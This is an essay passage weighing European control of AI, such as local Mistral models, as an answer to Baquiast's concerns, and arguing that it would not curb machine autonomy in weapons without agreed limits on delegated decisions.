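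A current version of the remedy is for Europeans to run AI that they control. SKEMA Publika (2026) points out that an organisation that relies on a foreign model to sort its data or run its production lines can keep working only as long as the model's publisher allows. Installing open or local models, such as those of the French company Mistral AI, on secure infrastructure would reduce that risk.

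This would answer Baquiast's complaint about American predators. It would do much less about machine autonomy, because a drone running a European model can also choose its own target, and a European agency has just as much footage to review. If he is right that competition drives the process, a stronger Europe might speed it up by adding another competitor. To slow it down, the competitors would have to agree on limits to the decisions people may hand to machines, and Baquiast doesn't suggest any.
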